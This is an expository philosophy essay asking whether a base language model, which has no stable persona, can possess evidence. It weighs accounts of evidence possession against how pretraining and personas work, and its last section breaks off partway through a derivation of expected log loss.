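# Can a base language model with no stable persona have evidence?

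## What a base model is and what it means to have evidence

A base language model is a neural network that has been trained to predict how texts continue and has had no further training. Its training corpus, the text it learned from, was written by millions of authors who disagree on many subjects, and the model can write like many of them. The chatbots that most people use start as base models, which developers train further until they write by default as one stable character, a helpful assistant.

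Whether a base model can have evidence is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. One argument is that it cannot, because evidence belongs to a subject with goals and a single point of view, and a base model has neither. The main reply is that the network is itself a predictor, and its evidence is its whole training corpus. A third position is that the evidence belongs to the characters the network can write as, or to single conversations. Judging between these positions requires a fairly exact idea of what a base model does and what "having evidence" means.

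### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a context (the text so far), it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again on the longer text.

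Pretraining is the process that sets the probabilities. At each position in the corpus, the training program compares the network's prediction with the token that actually follows, and computes a loss, a number for how bad the prediction was:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

If the next token is "all", the loss is −log 0.44, about 0.82 in natural logarithms. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. If the network had given the right token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The program averages the losses over a batch of text and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average, then repeats this with the next batch. The corpora are very large. Jurafsky and Martin mention Dolma, an open collection of English web pages, academic papers, code, books and social media that contains three trillion tokens.

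Because the loss is logarithmic, if "all" follows a certain kind of context 44 times in 100, a network gets the lowest average loss by giving it a probability of exactly 0.44. So pretraining pushes the network towards probabilities that match how people write, without directly taking into account whether what they write is true. If the corpus includes a horoscope that reads "Leos will have good luck in March", the network lowers its loss by predicting those words, whether or not Leos had good luck.

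### Personas, and how an assistant differs from a base model

In an invented example, a capable base model is given the opening "After thirty years as a physicist, I still meet people who ask whether Saturn affects their lives. I tell them that". It will tend to continue with something like "its pull on them is too weak to notice". With "an astrologer" in place of "a physicist", a likely continuation is "it comes back every twenty-nine years to test what they have built". The model's weights are the same in both cases, and only the context has changed, but that changes the sort of author who would probably have written the text.

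Published cases look much like this. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) gave a model a story about Pat, who watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story introduced Pat as a physicist, the model had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added in the narrator's voice that this was wrong. The model was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, so it was not a pure base model. Andreas also cites an experiment using questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. A context that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of true answers from roughly 38% to 58%. A context full of conspiracy theories on topics unrelated to the questions lowered it to below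 20%.

Researchers call the characters in such cases personas. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, counts real people, fictional characters and AI systems as personas if the network has learned to simulate them. One text can involve several personas. In the essay's example, a base model helped write a short story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To predict that text well, the network has to model what Linda and David each want and know, and what kind of author is telling the story. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can come to adopt a persona through its training or its context. In a base model, the choice of persona depends almost entirely on the context.

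An assistant, unlike a base model, has a default character. *The many masks LLMs wear*, a February 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, illustrates the difference. Given "What's the capital of France?", a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany, Italy and the UK, because lists of questions are common in its training data. If the context looks like a transcript in which a user asks an assistant the question, the base model will probably give the right answer, and then write the user's next question too. Developers make the assistant role permanent through post-training. Typically they first train the model on sample conversations in which the assistant replies well, then collect human judgements of rival replies and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more probable. Marks and colleagues regard the resulting character as one more persona, which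 post-training has selected and refined.

Text can therefore affect a base model in two ways. During pretraining, it changes the weights, and the change lasts. After pretraining, it can serve as context. The network may adapt to that context a good deal (this is called in-context learning), but the weights stay fixed and nothing carries over to the next text.

### Evidence for something, and having it

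The word "evidence" covers two relations that are easy to confuse. The first holds between facts and hypotheses. On a standard definition, set out in Williamson's *E = K, but what about R?*, e is evidence for h when e raises the probability of h, that is, when P(h | e) is greater than P(h). This can be true even if nobody has noticed it. The second relation holds between a fact and someone who has it as evidence. Dunn (2010), in *Bayesian Epistemology and Having Evidence*, complains that philosophers who work with probabilities have written a great deal about the first relation and very little about the second.

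Beddor, in *Prospects for Evidentialism*, uses the example of a tree to distinguish a fact being evidence for something from a person having that evidence. The tree has 52 rings, which is excellent evidence that it is 52 years old. But Clara has never examined the tree or heard anything about it, so the fact is not part of her evidence, and she would not be justified in concluding from it that the tree is 52. Beddor's Evidence Possession Question is what it takes for a subject to possess a proposition as part of its evidence at a given time.

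The question for base models, too, is whether they possess evidence. The training corpus is full of facts that are evidence for other facts, but a hard disk with a copy of the corpus contains the same facts, and few people would say the disk has evidence. Possession of evidence matters a great deal in philosophy generally. *Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee, 1985) defends the view that a belief is justified for someone exactly when it fits the evidence that person has. On that view, a subject with no evidence can hardly have justified beliefs about the world.

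According to Williamson, evidence has three roles. It rules out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it. For example, if trees of a certain kind add one ring a year, the evidence that a tree has 52 rings rules out the hypothesis that it is thirty years old. Evidence is also what a good hypothesis explains, as the tree's age explains the number of rings, and what probabilities are conditional on, the e in P(h | e). Williamson argues from these roles that evidence must consist of propositions, because a proposition about a lump of wood, unlike the wood itself, can be inconsistent with a hypothesis. He also argues that these propositions must be true, because a false one would rule out true hypotheses.

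A corpus is a collection of texts and a network is a collection of numbers. If evidence must consist of propositions, then anyone who holds that a base model has evidence has to say which propositions that evidence contains. It might contain the proposition that a certain sentence was written, or the proposition that what the sentence says is true.

### What possession takes

The simplest answer to the possession question is that S has p as evidence at a time if and only if S believes p at that time. This makes evidence too easy to acquire. Beddor imagines Clarence, who believes for no good reason that he will be president one day. On this view, that proposition is part of his evidence. Since it entails itself, his evidence gives it the strongest possible support, and his belief is justified simply because he holds it.

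The same problem arises for credences, or degrees of confidence, if we count whatever a subject has become certain of as evidence. In an example of Dunn's, Tom and Pete step out of an air-conditioned building in New York. Tom becomes certain that New York is hot, while Pete becomes certain, for no reason, that Sydney is hot. Both then adjust their other credences perfectly, but only Tom seems to have gained any evidence.

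On the belief view, whether a base model has evidence depends on whether the network believes anything, and researchers disagree about that. Andreas built a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. Some of its authors accepted one set of propositions, some accepted a conflicting set, and some accepted both. He trained a small network only to predict the text. Each article it then generated tended to fit one kind of author, and he could identify which kind with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state five tokens into the article. But the articles contradicted one another. He concluded that there is no reason to expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to have, as a whole, a belief about any proposition, and that only the authors it simulates have beliefs.

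Later results suggest that, at least in assistants, something may stay more stable than the personas. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity, to score statements as true or false. Prompting a model into a role reliably changed what it wrote but changed the scores much less, although falsehoods the character would have accepted scored closer to true than those he would have rejected. These were post-trained models, so the stability could come from post-training, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be tracking something like how likely a statement is to appear in text.

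*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which was whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They then tested whether a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, would predict the answers. It did so well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. The method suits assistants because it relies on replies to instructions, whereas a base model replies to an instruction only if a reply is the likely continuation. The belief view therefore gives assistants a fair claim to evidence, provided one accepts interpretationism, but leaves the base model's claim doubtful.

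A natural repair for Clarence's case is to require justified belief, so that S has p as evidence if and only if S is justified in believing p. This excludes Clarence, but it is circular, at least for anyone who follows Feldman and Conee in explaining justification by evidence, because evidence would now be explained by justification. The circle is also a practical problem for a base model. To learn whether the network has evidence, one would first have to settle whether its beliefs (if it has any) are justified, and an evidentialist settles that by looking at its evidence.

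Williamson holds that a subject's evidence is exactly what the subject knows, which he abbreviates as E=K. Since nobody can know a falsehood, E=K explains why evidence is always true. It also means that subjects can be wrong about their own evidence. A zoo visitor who mistakes a cleverly painted mule for a zebra wrongly thinks that his evidence includes having seen a zebra.

The most discussed objection to E=K is that it leaves some subjects with too little evidence. Williamson considers Thomas Kelly's case of a demon who gives someone a perfect illusion of blood on a knife. She believes there is blood on the knife but does not know it. She may never have formed the more cautious belief that there appears to be blood, so she may have no evidence for a belief that does not seem unreasonable. Williamson replies that she has good habits of mind in bad circumstances, and that we should not mistake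 good habits for support from the evidence.

Silva (2023), in *Awareness and the Possession of Reasons*, gives a different case, based on an objection by Errol Lord. A dinner guest, deep in conversation, stares at a carpet of coloured squares. Two of the seven colours are shades of blue, and each colour occurs equally often. The guest forms no beliefs about the carpet, and so knows nothing about its pattern. Yet it seems wrong of him not to believe that there are more blue squares than squares of any other colour, and only facts about the carpet that he already possesses could make it wrong. Some philosophers therefore hold that to possess a fact, a subject need only be in a position to know it. Silva instead requires that the subject be aware of it, or in a position to be.

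E=K is on the whole stricter than the belief view for a base model. If knowing requires believing, every doubt about the network's beliefs carries over, and nothing false in the corpus can count as evidence in its own right. E=K is more lenient in one way, because it doesn't require subjects to be able to tell what their evidence includes. A base model therefore can't be ruled out just because it cannot take stock of what it has learned. The weaker conditions could also matter, since at any moment a network uses only a small part of what its weights store.

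Many philosophers have tied evidence to experience instead. Feldman and Conee hold that when someone looks at a green lawn in daylight, the belief that fits their evidence is that there is something green ahead. Beddor distinguishes two versions of this view. On the first, a subject has p as evidence when they are having an experience with the content p. But suppose Erwin sees a vase that looks red after hearing that it is a white vase under a red light. This version implies that his evidence includes the proposition that the vase is red. It also leaves out tacit knowledge, the many things people know but are not currently thinking about. On the second version, the experiences themselves are the evidence. This implies that people are always justified in believing that they are having the experiences they are having, which is doubtful when the experience is a faint irritation.

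A base model's claim to have evidence is weakest on the view that evidence consists of experience. It has no senses, and whether it has experiences of any kind is an open question at best. Even if "experience" included processing a context, it would still exclude the training corpus, because pretraining ends before anyone runs the finished network. Whatever the network retains from the corpus is in much the same position as tacit knowledge.

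Beddor also considers the view that S has p as evidence when S believes p and a reliable process formed the belief. Dunn defends a related account. The standard objection is the case of Norman, who doesn't know that he is clairvoyant. His clairvoyance reliably leads him to believe that the president is in New York, but many philosophers judge that this belief is unjustified. The reliability view may be the easiest of these views for a base model to satisfy, since it doesn't require an inner life and reliability can be measured. But pretraining directly measures only how reliably the model predicts the next token. How far that reliability extends to claims about the world depends on the corpus, and the model would still need to have beliefs.

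### Whose evidence

Each of these definitions refers to a subject, S, that believes p, knows p, is having an experience, or formed the belief reliably. Feldman and Conee write of "the evidence S has", and Williamson of the evidence that a given agent has. We can't apply any of these definitions until we say what S is.

It is obvious who would have the evidence in Clara's case, because if she examines the tree, the same woman counts the rings, remembers the number and draws the conclusion. The answer is less obvious for a base model. Pretraining shaped the weights, a particular run of the network on a particular context produces the text, and the opinions in the text seem to belong to a physicist or an astrologer. The dispute over base models begins with what is supposed to have the evidence, and there are four main candidates.

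S might be the network, the single set of weights that generates all of the model's text. Its evidence would then come from the training corpus, or from as much of the corpus as the weights retain.

S might be the network in one context. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use "virtual instance" for a model as it runs through a single conversation, regardless of hardware. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to similar entities, which are bound to the thread of a conversation. Such a subject would have the context as evidence, and perhaps also whatever the weights contribute.

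S might be a character. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs and goals to a network, but not to characters like David and Linda. The physicist's evidence would then be measurements and calculations, and the astrologer's would be something else, even though the same network writes both characters.

There may also be nothing that fills the place of S. The corpus would then still be evidence for many things, just as the rings are evidence of the tree's age even when Clara is elsewhere, but the base model would contain nobody who had that evidence.

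## The case that a base model has no one in it to have evidence

The view that nothing fills the place of S is the conclusion of a short argument:

1. Only a subject can possess evidence.
2. A subject needs a single point of view, and it needs goals.
3. A base model has neither a single point of view nor goals.
4. Therefore a base model possesses no evidence.

This version combines claims that different authors defend separately. Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, argues that an agent needs a single point of view, though her subject is agency rather than evidence. Robert Stalnaker, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett connect belief with desire, which supports the requirement of goals. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, denies that a bare language model believes or knows anything. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines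 Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to the whole argument. They hold that language models are "not epistemic agents", partly because the models have no goals and partly because nothing inside them could test, withdraw or defend a claim. But they are writing about how human and machine judgement differ, not about what it takes to have evidence.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, since every account of possession discussed above refers to an S that believes, knows or experiences something. Premise 2 sets two conditions, and a base model that failed either would have no evidence. So anyone who claims that the network has evidence has to show, for each condition, that the network meets it or that a subject doesn't need to.

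### Why a subject might need one point of view

On Columbia University's *Carol Rovane* page, Rovane describes her first book as a study of three kinds of point of view: a bodily one, which animals have; a phenomenological one, which belongs to consciousness; and a rational one, from which someone deliberates. The argument about base models needs only the rational kind, so it can leave open whether a network is conscious, and it doesn't count the lack of a body against the network.

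For Rovane, a rational point of view consists of the thoughts that together form the proper basis of an agent's deliberation. An agent deliberates to reach an all-things-considered judgement about what would be best, given everything it thinks. To do this, it has to remove contradictions among its beliefs, set priorities among its values, work out its options, and draw out what its thoughts together imply.

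One of Rovane's examples is the Manhattan Project. General Groves, the army officer in charge, wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security. Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they meet, and told them not to arrive with conclusions to defend, because their task was to work out what all their findings meant taken together. Suppose two teams' measurements show that a design will fail, but only when combined. If the teams never meet, each measurement is part of someone's evidence, but no one has the evidence that the design will fail. Once the scientists pool their results and reason from them together, the group has that evidence. Rovane considers such a group an agent with a point of view distinct from those of its members.

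Rovane contrasts pooling with voting. Suppose A and B together entail C. One judge on a panel of three accepts all three claims, one accepts only A, and one accepts only B. A majority then votes for A and for B but against C, even though no judge has made a mistake. According to Rovane, this happens because people who vote the same way often have different reasons, so their votes on a series of questions need not form a single line of thought.

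Pretraining looks more like counting votes than like Oppenheimer's meetings. If two thirds of the authors in a corpus assert A, two thirds assert B and one third assert C, a network lowers its loss by matching those proportions. The proportions are consistent as probabilities, but they only reflect how opinion is spread among the authors, and the network can match them without working out whether C is true.

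The requirement of total evidence gives a second reason for wanting unity, this time from the theory of evidence itself. Schurz, who traces the principle to Rudolf Carnap's work of 1950, states it like this: to estimate the probability of a hypothesis H rationally, one should take its probability conditional on all the relevant evidence available to "the epistemic subject". If E is that total evidence, then

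P_actual(H) = P(H | E)

The right probability depends on the whole of E. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients with a bad cough have pneumonia, but only 1% of those with a bad cough and a clear X-ray do. One nurse has heard a patient's bad cough, and another has seen his clear X-ray. Someone who knows both facts should put the probability of pneumonia at 1%, while the first nurse, who knows only about the cough, should put it at 10%. If the nurses never talk, it makes no sense to ask for "the" probability on the clinic's evidence until we decide whether the clinic is a subject whose evidence includes both facts. So we can't apply the principle without first settling where one subject's evidence stops.

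A corpus contains the writing of millions of people, including the physicist's measurements and the astrologer's charts. When a base model continues the astrologer's column, it predicts an astrologer's words. It doesn't need to weigh the charts against the measurements and decide whether Saturn affects anyone's life.

One objection is that people don't meet this standard either. *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* raises a version of this objection by pointing to statistical methods that leave out part of the experimental data because using all of it would be too unwieldy. But defenders of the requirement can ask only that people try to meet it. *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence* (2022) says we should "endeavor" to take all the relevant evidence at our disposal into account. Rovane similarly accepts that agents usually fall short of an all-things-considered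 judgement. In her view, a commitment to that ideal makes someone a single agent, and makes it reasonable to criticise them for missing it. The publisher's summary of Rovane (1997) calls this a commitment to "overall rational unity".

This makes the unity condition easier for people to meet and harder for a base model. A historian who notices that two of her chapters contradict each other has a problem by her own standards. When a base model writes a physicist's denial in one context and an astrologer's assertion of the same claim in another, its training doesn't count the contradiction as a failure, because pretraining rewards likely continuations and both texts were likely.

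Rovane's account still doesn't fully support the argument. She holds that rational unity always takes effort and will, that groups can achieve it, and that parts of a single human life can have it separately. This doesn't rule out a unified network, so premise 3 has to rest on facts about how base models work. Her account also concerns reflective agents, who can explain and answer for their choices. A dog that hears a key in the lock seems to have evidence that someone is home, though it has presumably never attempted an all-things-considered judgement. To cover the dog, the condition would have to be weaker, perhaps that a subject's pieces of evidence can combine to guide what it does. If human minds are fragmented, they might not meet even this weaker condition.

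### Why a subject might need goals

The case for goals starts from interpretationism, the view behind Smolin and Wilder's experiment. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), philosophers like Davidson and Dennett hold that a believer's behaviour, verbal or not, must make sense as rational given the beliefs and desires attributed to it.

Belief and desire come as a pair on this view. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate the point with two definitions that Stalnaker gave in 1984. In slightly simplified form:

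- To desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true.
- To believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true.

The definitions of belief and desire each refer to the other. Suppose Ana picks up an umbrella on her way out. If she wants to stay dry, this suggests that she believes it will rain. If she wants to avoid sunburn, it suggests that she believes the sun will be strong. If she didn't want anything, we would have no reason to attribute one belief to her rather than another. In Stalnaker's terms, a thing without desires can't have a disposition to satisfy them, so it can't have beliefs.

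If a base model has no goals and therefore no beliefs, it has no evidence on accounts that define evidence as what a subject believes, what it knows, or what it believes through a reliable process. This argument doesn't work on accounts that don't require belief, such as those that identify evidence with experience, but there are other reasons to doubt that a base model has evidence on those accounts.

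The main rival to interpretationism is representationalism, the view that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. This view sounds more favourable to a network, and Goldstein and Levinstein think it makes the question easier to settle, since researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a model. But they note that even on representationalist views like Jerry Fodor's, a belief has to play the right role in a larger system and generally can't be separated entirely from desires. The goals condition therefore has some support outside interpretationism, though that support is weaker. Some subjects may also be counterexamples to this condition, because they seem to have evidence without wanting anything.

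### Why a base model seems to have neither

Shanahan (2022) argues that when a bare language model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", it is giving the words most likely to follow in the vast body of human text. It does the same when it completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", or a sentence about where Frodo returned after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire". A human reader takes the first sentence to be about the real world, the second to be a line in a nursery rhyme and the third to be about an imaginary world. Shanahan argues that these differences don't exist at the level of what the model does.

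His argument about knowledge has the same form. A model may give "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". He says that even if this amounts to knowing which word is likely to come next, it is not knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He allows that a model "contains" knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does. He also thinks it makes sense to ask whether a whole dialogue system has beliefs, although simple systems don't have any.

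Shanahan grants that one might argue that a network knows which words tend to follow others, and this concession could matter more than he suggests. If the network did know this, then on Williamson's view that evidence is what a subject knows, it would have some evidence, all of it about text. This shows that Shanahan's examples are mainly reasons to doubt that the network has evidence about countries and astronauts, and do little to rule out evidence about text.

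*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that belief has a special standard of correctness, which is truth. If someone falsely believes that he is the head chef at a French restaurant, the belief is defective even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen. Not every representation is subject to that standard, so a model may store information in its internal states without those states being beliefs. Pretraining applies a different standard, under which a prediction is correct if it matches the text, as the horoscope example showed.

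*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) states most clearly that a base model has no goals, and explicitly focuses on base models. It distinguishes the simulator, which is the model together with the procedure for sampling tokens, from the simulacra, which are the characters it generates. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals if the model plays the character convincingly. The paper argues that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". It also denies that the simulator is a hidden schemer playing many parts for its own purposes, and that a base model has an authentic voice. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) extends the point to reasons. It argues that a suitably fine-tuned and prompted model answers factual questions as if it believed its answers and had good reasons to believe them,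 but has no desires in any literal sense, including a desire to help.

Marks and colleagues are less sure, and leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. They contrast two pictures of the network. In one, it is an alien creature that plays the assistant for its own inscrutable reasons. In the other, it is like an operating system or simulation engine, which runs the character without using it for anything. Premise 3 is true only if something like the second picture is right about base models.

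Shanahan and colleagues also have an example that bears on unity. Someone asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object at the start. The chatbot, they argue, picks nothing, and simply gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, the chatbot names an object consistent with everything so far. If the guesser then asks the program to generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object, which also fits. It could hardly do this if it had settled on one object at the beginning. (They note that a system with a hidden notepad could write its choice down.)

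Several kinds of author could have written the first few lines of a text, and each further line rules some out. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes the model as "maintaining a distribution over possible characters" instead of playing one definite role. If that is right, a base model often lacks a settled point of view even within a single text. Still, a distribution over possible authors is itself a definite state of the network, and it resembles the state of a reader who can't yet tell who wrote the page. The network could still have a point of view even if no one character is in place.

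Attempts to edit a model's beliefs run into the same difficulty. Researchers can change a network's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) argues that if the network simulates agents and isn't one itself, it is unclear whose belief such an edit has changed. Suppose an editor makes a base model complete "Saturn's largest moon is" with a false name. The edit might have changed what the model's simulated physicists believe, what its simulated schoolchildren believe, or what the model treats as true regardless of who is writing. When an edit fails to carry over to related questions, the editing method may be bad, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may only have been imitating its pretraining text.

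Goldstein and Levinstein are fairly sympathetic to the idea of minds in language models, but they call instability "potentially the most serious threat to LLM folk psychology". Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means.

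They suggest two replies, but neither gives much support to the idea that the base network itself has beliefs and desires. The first is that each session produces a different agent, so the agent playing chess on Tuesday wants to win and has no interest in the poetry that another agent was writing on Monday. On this view, the beliefs and desires belong to the session, and the network has none. The second is that the varied behaviour serves a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes. This may fit an assistant, since developers train assistants to give replies that people prefer. But a base model has had no such training, and its context often includes no user to please. A defender of this reply would have to name another stable goal, most obviously accurate prediction.

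The best evidence against instability also comes from assistants. When Smolin and Wilder estimated a model's degree of belief from one set of answers and used it to predict the rest, the predictions for highly capable models put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions stayed accurate for a kind of request or a subject area that the researchers had left out when fitting their method. These results make it hard to argue that all language models are too erratic to have beliefs. But instability in a weak assistant is a defect that better training can reduce, whereas a base model is trained to reproduce the variation between authors who disagree, and a better one will reproduce it more faithfully.

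Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the much more sweeping claim that text generation involves no model of the world at any scale. They describe it as a random walk on a graph, in which each token leads to the next with a certain probability. Premise 3 doesn't depend on this claim, and there is good evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network to predict tokens using only lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes applied to its internal activity could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, so the network was keeping track of the board. A defender of premise 3 can accept this, because a system might represent the world in detail while its behaviour is too disorganised to count as acting on beliefs and desires.

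### The network as a library or an instrument

If base models have no evidence, the usual explanation for why they are so informative is that they pass on what other people have found out. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop her idea into a position they call bibliotechnism, on which models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A library holds evidence that chemists and historians have collected, and readers acquire some of it by reading, but nobody concludes that the building itself has evidence.

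Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that what chatbots produce is literally meaningless, because they have no communicative intentions and don't follow linguistic conventions, and that people treat it as meaningful in a kind of make-believe, as an audience treats a banana as a dagger when an actor uses it as one. But someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou" still learns something, which Mallory compares to learning from a measuring device. A thermometer reading can give a nurse evidence that a patient has a fever without the thermometer having any evidence itself.

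*Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply to the view Quattrociocchi and colleagues defend, takes this further. Much the same model can be part of two quite different arrangements for giving a clinician information. One may record where each claim came from, let people contest it, and make clear who is responsible, while the other may do none of this. The difference in reliability and accountability then comes from the practice around the model. If that is right, a model can have great epistemic value without having any evidence, so its usefulness is a poor argument that it has evidence.

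Karl Popper's *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968) helps explain how there could be knowledge or evidence in a base model with nobody to have it. Popper argued that theories, problems and arguments, once written down, belong to a world of objective knowledge that doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. One of his examples is a set of books of logarithm tables, calculated and printed by a computer. The books might sit in libraries for years, and nobody might ever look at some of the figures. Popper held that each figure still contains objective knowledge, as long as someone could in principle understand it. A base model's weights might belong to the same world, although a reader can get at what they contain only by running the network.

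Peter Achinstein's *The Book of Evidence* (2001) does something similar for evidence. In 1883 Heinrich Hertz found that an electric field did not deflect cathode rays, and concluded that the rays carried no charge. In 1897 J. J. Thomson used a better vacuum and did deflect them. Achinstein says Hertz's result was evidence for his conclusion relative to an epistemic situation, meaning a combination of what someone knows and what they aren't in a position to know. An epistemic situation is an abstract type, and nobody has to be in one. A pretraining corpus could therefore contain excellent evidence relative to the situation of someone who had read and understood all of it, even though no such reader exists.

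Popper and Achinstein describe knowledge and evidence that don't need a possessor. This doesn't show that a base model lacks evidence, because there could still be a possessor. But it removes a motive for looking for one, since the information in the corpus would still be there even if the network turns out not to be anyone.

### Names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald first consider the objection that language models, unlike libraries and photocopiers, write new sentences. They think the library view can answer it, because a library-like technology can produce new sentences whose meaning is borrowed from human writers. A photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because a causal chain links it to a word that a person wrote. They imagine a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with others from its data and turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in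 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words and grammatical structure inherit their meaning from human writers. Language models are more complicated, but they too produce intelligible text because their data is intelligible, and would produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and list some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved with the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no human writer in the training data had used it for him, so the name can't have inherited its reference from that data. In their second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard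 characters, names its parts and describes it using the names, so the things named are new too.

They consider four other possible sources of the reference and find problems with each. Human feedback in post-training can't be essential if models without it can do the task too. The developers' intentions vary, and it would be odd if the same network's words had meaning when one team built it as a chatbot but not when another built it to measure sentence probabilities. The user's intentions are missing if a random process produces the prompt. They think the reader's intentions are the most promising source, but this option threatens to count too much as meaningful, including marks that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence.

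On a standard theory, anyone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. Language models can meet this requirement if they have beliefs, desires and intentions, and interpretationists can say that they do. According to Lederman and Mahowald, attributing such states explains behaviour well if the resulting predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will go on to say that Lu teaches students and reads French. It is much easier to explain this by saying that the model believes Lu is a professor than by appealing to its weights and training data. Interpretationism, which gave the best case for the goals condition, thus also gives a case that language models meet it. The standard isn't very high, either, since many philosophers think that spiders and fish have beliefs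 and desires.

This reply applies less clearly to a base model, though. The Starlight example comes from a post-trained system, and Lederman and Mahowald only conjecture that models without human feedback would do well enough at such tasks. The example also resembles the guessing game. ChatGPT may not have settled on Robespierre when it introduced the name, in which case it could not yet have intended the name for anyone. The picture example avoids this problem, because it is already in the context when the model names the parts of the picture. Defenders of the library view can also deny that the new names refer to anything, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with that option.

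Even if an intention lies behind a new name, it may not be the network's. The decision to call somebody Marion Starlight belongs to one conversation, and in another the same weights might use the name for someone else or never produce it. The beliefs about Lu also belong to one conversation, because they depend on a sentence in its context. An interpretationist could attribute these intentions and beliefs to the conversation, or to the character speaking in it, and still agree with Shanahan that the base network has none. The novel names therefore count against the claim that nothing in a running model has beliefs and goals, but they give much less support to the claim that the network has a single point of view from which to hold evidence.

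## The case that the network is a predictor whose evidence is its training data

According to the main reply to this argument, the network can be a single subject even though the beliefs and intentions in its text vary from one context to the next. A pollster who has interviewed ten thousand people about astrology expects physicists to say that Saturn has no effect on anyone's life, and astrologers to say that it does. She can consistently expect these contradictory statements because they come from different people. She has a single set of opinions about what people say, and the interviews are her evidence for it.

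According to the reply, a base model is in much the same position. The network is a single predictor, its training corpus takes the place of the interviews, and the physicist and the astrologer are people whose words it predicts. When it continues their two columns in opposite ways, it is applying one set of probabilities to two different contexts. The comparison between pretraining and counting votes is then less damaging too, because whoever keeps a tally can have a perfectly consistent view of how the votes are spread, even if the tally doesn't express any group's considered judgement.

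### The corpus and the distribution

On this account, a model's evidence is its training corpus, and it is a mistake to call that evidence the "training distribution". The training distribution is the wider pattern of text from which the corpus is supposed to be a sample. It gives a probability to every possible text, including texts that nobody has written, so no training program can show it to a network. The program shows the network the corpus, and the network's weights come to approximate the distribution.

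A gambler who tosses a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads has the tosses as evidence. He infers the coin's bias from them, and he may get it wrong. In the same way, the corpus could be a network's evidence, from which the network infers the distribution. If the distribution itself were the evidence, a network that had processed ten pages would have the same evidence as one that had processed three trillion tokens from the same source.

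The coin analogy is imperfect because a coin has a bias whether or not anyone tosses it, but it is less clear that text has one true distribution. Developers decide which websites to include, which pages to throw out and which to repeat, and different decisions imply different distributions. The "true" probability of a token is therefore its probability given an idealised source that the developers partly define.

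### Why log loss rewards an accurate forecast

The reply calls the network a predictor, and the main reason to do so is that the loss rewards it for matching how often each token really follows a context. A case with only two possible tokens shows why. Suppose that after a certain context the next token is "round" with probability p and "flat" with probability 1 − p, and that the network gives "round" a probability of q. Its expected loss is:

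L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)
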